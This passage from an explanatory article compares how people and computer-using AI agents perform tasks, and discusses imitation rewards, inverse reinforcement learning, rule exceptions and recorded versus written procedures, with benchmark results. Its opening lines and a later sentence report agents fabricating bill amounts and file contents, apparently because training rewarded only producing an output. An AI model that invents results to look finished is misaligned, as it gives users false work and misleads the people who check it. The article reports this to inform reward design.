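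They suspect that training agents only on whether they produce an output encourages this kind of fabrication. A check that traced each amount back to a bill would catch it, whether the agent read the bills one by one or wrote a program to read them.

### Newer comparisons

These agents are more than a year old and current ones are much more capable, so the scores are out of date. A newer paper, *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), also found that people and agents differ mainly in their smaller steps, but it uses existing recordings, so its agents may not be much newer. The recordings cover 30 tasks done by eight sighted people, eight blind people who used screen readers, and an agent working in each of these two ways.

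The researchers scored similarity from 0 to 100 by comparing how often the same short sequences appeared. For clicks and keystrokes, the standard agent scored 42.8 against sighted people, who scored 86.2 against one another. For methods, such as opening a file or editing text, the agent scored 73.5 against sighted people, who scored 76.8 against one another. The agents often left out steps that people took, such as looking for help or closing spare windows.

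The blind participants used only the keyboard, while pointing and clicking made up 58% of the sighted participants' actions. Yet the two groups mostly used the same methods. A reward for matching sighted people's clicks would therefore penalise a blind person who did the task correctly. Rewarding the use of the same methods would avoid this, but it would not stop an agent from making up the contents of a file.

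### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, tried rewarding a match directly. They split solutions to hard mathematics problems into steps, showed a small model the problem and the expert's steps so far, and rewarded it for writing a next step that resembled the expert's:

reward = 2 × length of matching text ÷ (length of the model's step + length of the expert's step)

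If the expert's step has 40 words, the model's has 60, and 30 words match, the reward is 0.6. A valid step in different words scores badly. The model could reason privately before each step, and this reasoning did not affect its reward.

Although this measure is crude, the method worked better than imitation or training on right answers alone, and it worked best when used before training on right answers. The model rarely solved such hard problems by itself, so outcome supervision gave it little to learn from. Matching an expert can therefore be a useful first stage of training, even if it would be a poor final goal.

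Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward under which an expert's behaviour would be close to the best possible, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that scores well on a given reward. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) traces the inverse problem to Ng and Russell (2000). An inferred reward can apply to situations that the recordings don't cover. For example, a model that imitates a driver might learn to slow down only outside the schools in the recordings, while a model that infers a penalty for driving fast near children could also slow down outside a school the driver never passed.

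Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to written reasoning. Their method, R-AIRL, trains two models in turn. One writes solutions, and the other, called the critic, estimates the probability *p* that each token (a word or part of a word) belongs to good reasoning. The reward is:

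reward for a token = ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))

A probability of 0.9 gives a reward of about +2.2, 0.5 gives 0, and 0.1 gives about −2.2. The first model writes eight solutions to each problem, and training reinforces those with above-average rewards. The critic keeps learning from the new solutions.

If the critic's examples of good reasoning all came from experts and its bad examples all came from the model, it could succeed just by recognising the experts' style. Fanconi and colleagues therefore mixed the sources:

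- **Good examples:** the experts' solutions, and the model's own solutions that reached the expert's answer
- **Bad examples:** the model's solutions that reached a different answer, and experts' solutions with errors added, such as a plus sign changed to a minus

In a test with a smaller model, comparing the answers raised accuracy on GSM8K's school word problems from 31% to 56%.

The researchers tried having the critic score every token, every fifteenth token or only the last one. These are average accuracies across three models, on GSM8K and on sets of science and medical questions:

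| Training | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro (mostly science) | MedReason (medicine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the experts' solutions | 71.1% | 49.7% | 70.8% |
| Learned reward, every fifteenth token | 78.1% | 46.9% | 70.6% |
| Learned reward, last token only | 85.6% | 49.1% | 71.2% |
| Right answers | 88.0% | 53.0% | 74.6% |

The best version of the learned reward beat imitation in seven of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, but rewarding correct answers beat both in all nine. Scoring every token was the least stable option and left one model at 38.4% on GSM8K, compared with 85.8% when the critic scored only the last token.

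The last-token version is close to outcome supervision, because the critic learns what counts as good partly by comparing final answers. Its success is therefore weak evidence for rewarding experts' steps. The critic that scored every token was more useful for finding mistakes. When Fanconi and colleagues changed one number or operator in a correct solution, the reward fell most steeply within one token of the change 48% to 66% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance. However, this critic had been trained on similar errors.

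These "demonstrations" also don't record anyone at work. People wrote the GSM8K solutions as clean explanations, and language models wrote the MMLU-Pro and MedReason ones. The expert in Deng's study was DeepSeek-R1. Such solutions are tidied up, like published proofs, so a reward inferred from them could discourage trial and error. *Escaping the Verifier* partly avoids this by training its critic to tell experts' answers from the model's, which doesn't require the experts' reasoning.

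### Recording where a rule breaks down

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, propose recording the occasions when a rule failed. They argue that organisations give AI systems the rule but not the exceptions that experienced staff know about. Their method, O-I-B-A-R, has five parts, which they illustrate with customer service:

- **Open:** state the rule. When a customer disputes a renewal price, show sympathy before discussing solutions.
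- **Is:** say when it works. The customer is upset and has not yet said what they want.
- **But:** describe a real failure. A customer kept asking for a refund amount and became more frustrated as the agent kept sympathising.
- **Action:** find out whether this customer wants to be heard or wants a figure, then act accordingly.
- **Result:** if the action works, keep the rule and its limit. If it fails, adjust the limit or look for a missing factor, such as whether the customer thinks the offer is unfair.

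Comparing the success with the failure shows which fact matters, in this case what the customer needs. If the system cannot find that out, it should hand the case to a person. A developer could use the same record to reward a model for finding out what the customer needs rather than for sympathising every time.

Li and Zhao acknowledge that older methods, including cognitive task analysis, also involve learning from difficult cases. They have not tested their own method on workers or AI systems. They use a short program to confirm the logical point that a rule stating only when it applies cannot distinguish a case that needs a different action from one that needs a question. They also set out five hypotheses and a study design to test whether the recorded limits improve decisions.

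Permanent records of failure may make staff less willing to admit mistakes. Suppose the records of 100 similar, independent cases show no new factor. At 95% confidence, the chance that the next case will reveal one is below about 3%. If staff report only half of the cases that reveal a new factor, the limit is about 6%, but the records would look the same.

### Reasons that recordings leave out

A recording can show that someone reread the instructions, but not why. Wang and colleagues saw people reread instructions during long tasks and suggest that these people had forgotten details or wanted to clear up an ambiguity before the next step. A model with the whole instruction still in its context has little need to reread it for forgotten details, but might benefit from checking an ambiguity. Inverse reinforcement learning does not identify the person's reason, since a reward for rereading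 and a reward for clearing up ambiguities could both explain the recording.

People or models that label recordings may also make up reasons for what the worker did. *Kolab* (2026), a benchmark that uses videos of people working with AI, tells its annotators not to invent intentions that the evidence does not support. This instruction makes the labels more cautious, but annotators still can't recover a reason that the video didn't show.

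In *LegacyWorld*, Reintjes, Chand and colleagues (2026) compared recorded procedures with written ones. They gave agents 28 tasks in Windows software, such as adding a patient to a dental practice's records. In one condition, the agents received steps that people had written, with experts' help where needed. In the other, a language model had extracted the steps from one screen recording of an expert doing the task correctly.

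| Agent | Tasks completed with written steps | Tasks completed with recorded steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22 of 28 | 14 of 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 of 28 | 15 of 28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 28 | 13 of 28 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12 of 28 | 7 of 28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 2 of 28 | 3 of 28 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 of 28 | 1 of 28 |

The written steps worked better for all four agents that completed more than a few tasks. The lack of reasons in the recordings may not be the main cause, because the recordings also had no separate keystroke log and could miss shortcuts or quick actions. Each agent also tried each task only once per condition, and the steps served as instructions, not as a reward. Still, a written procedure can contain knowledge that a recording lacks, so developers should not assume that recordings are the better source. They could combine the two by questioning the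 person about the recording, as researchers did with the surgeons who taught colonoscopy.

### Habits that are not worth copying

Recordings of human work also include inefficient methods. In the data that Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues analysed, three screen-reader users converted a spreadsheet file to another format. One opened the "Save As" window with the F12 key and finished in 42 actions. Another went through the File menu and took 70, and the third moved through the menu item by item and took 100. A model rewarded for matching the third person would learn the longest method.

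Developers can filter out some bad habits. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes keeping only the demonstrations that earned high rewards, or giving better actions more weight in training. If the reward favoured fewer actions as well as success, either method would favour the F12 shortcut. But a filter based on results would keep a dangerous habit that rarely causes an accident, such as opening a pressurised gas vent too quickly.

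New recordings may also capture people managing AI instead of doing the job themselves. About a quarter of the human workflows in Wang's study involved AI tools. People who handed the whole task to AI shared only 40.3% of their steps with people who worked without it, and were 17.7% slower, partly because they had to check and fix its output. These figures are rough because only about three workflows were of this kind. Still, a developer would need to know which kind of work a recording shows before using it as an example of how to do the job.

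### Methods made for people

Even a method that works well for people may suit a machine badly. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark for computer-using agents, notes that people cope well with small interface changes or unexpected dialog boxes but can be slow at repetitive data entry. A procedure that saves a person typing may not help a program that can fill in 1,000 rows at once.

On some tasks, though, the human method is better. A freelancer in Wang's study tried to read images of bills with a program, but the program read them poorly and the freelancer abandoned the task. Wang and colleagues note that people often find it far easier to look at such images and type in the numbers. When the researchers gave an agent a human workflow for this task, it viewed the bills one by one, extracted the amounts and produced a correct spreadsheet.

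The Manus agent got stuck navigating the files in a data analysis task, and giving it a human workflow did not help. The agent probably had a workable method but could not carry it out. When a person collected the files for it, the agent completed the analysis 68.7% faster than a person working alone. These are single demonstrations, but they suggest that copying people helps most on tasks where a model has no workable method of its own. Such tasks will probably become rarer as models improve.

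People's standards may be worth rewarding for longer than their methods. Two of the three people who designed the company's web page made it work on phones and tablets as well as laptops, but none of the agents did. A developer could reward a model for making a page that works on a phone without requiring the model to arrange the page by hand in a design program.
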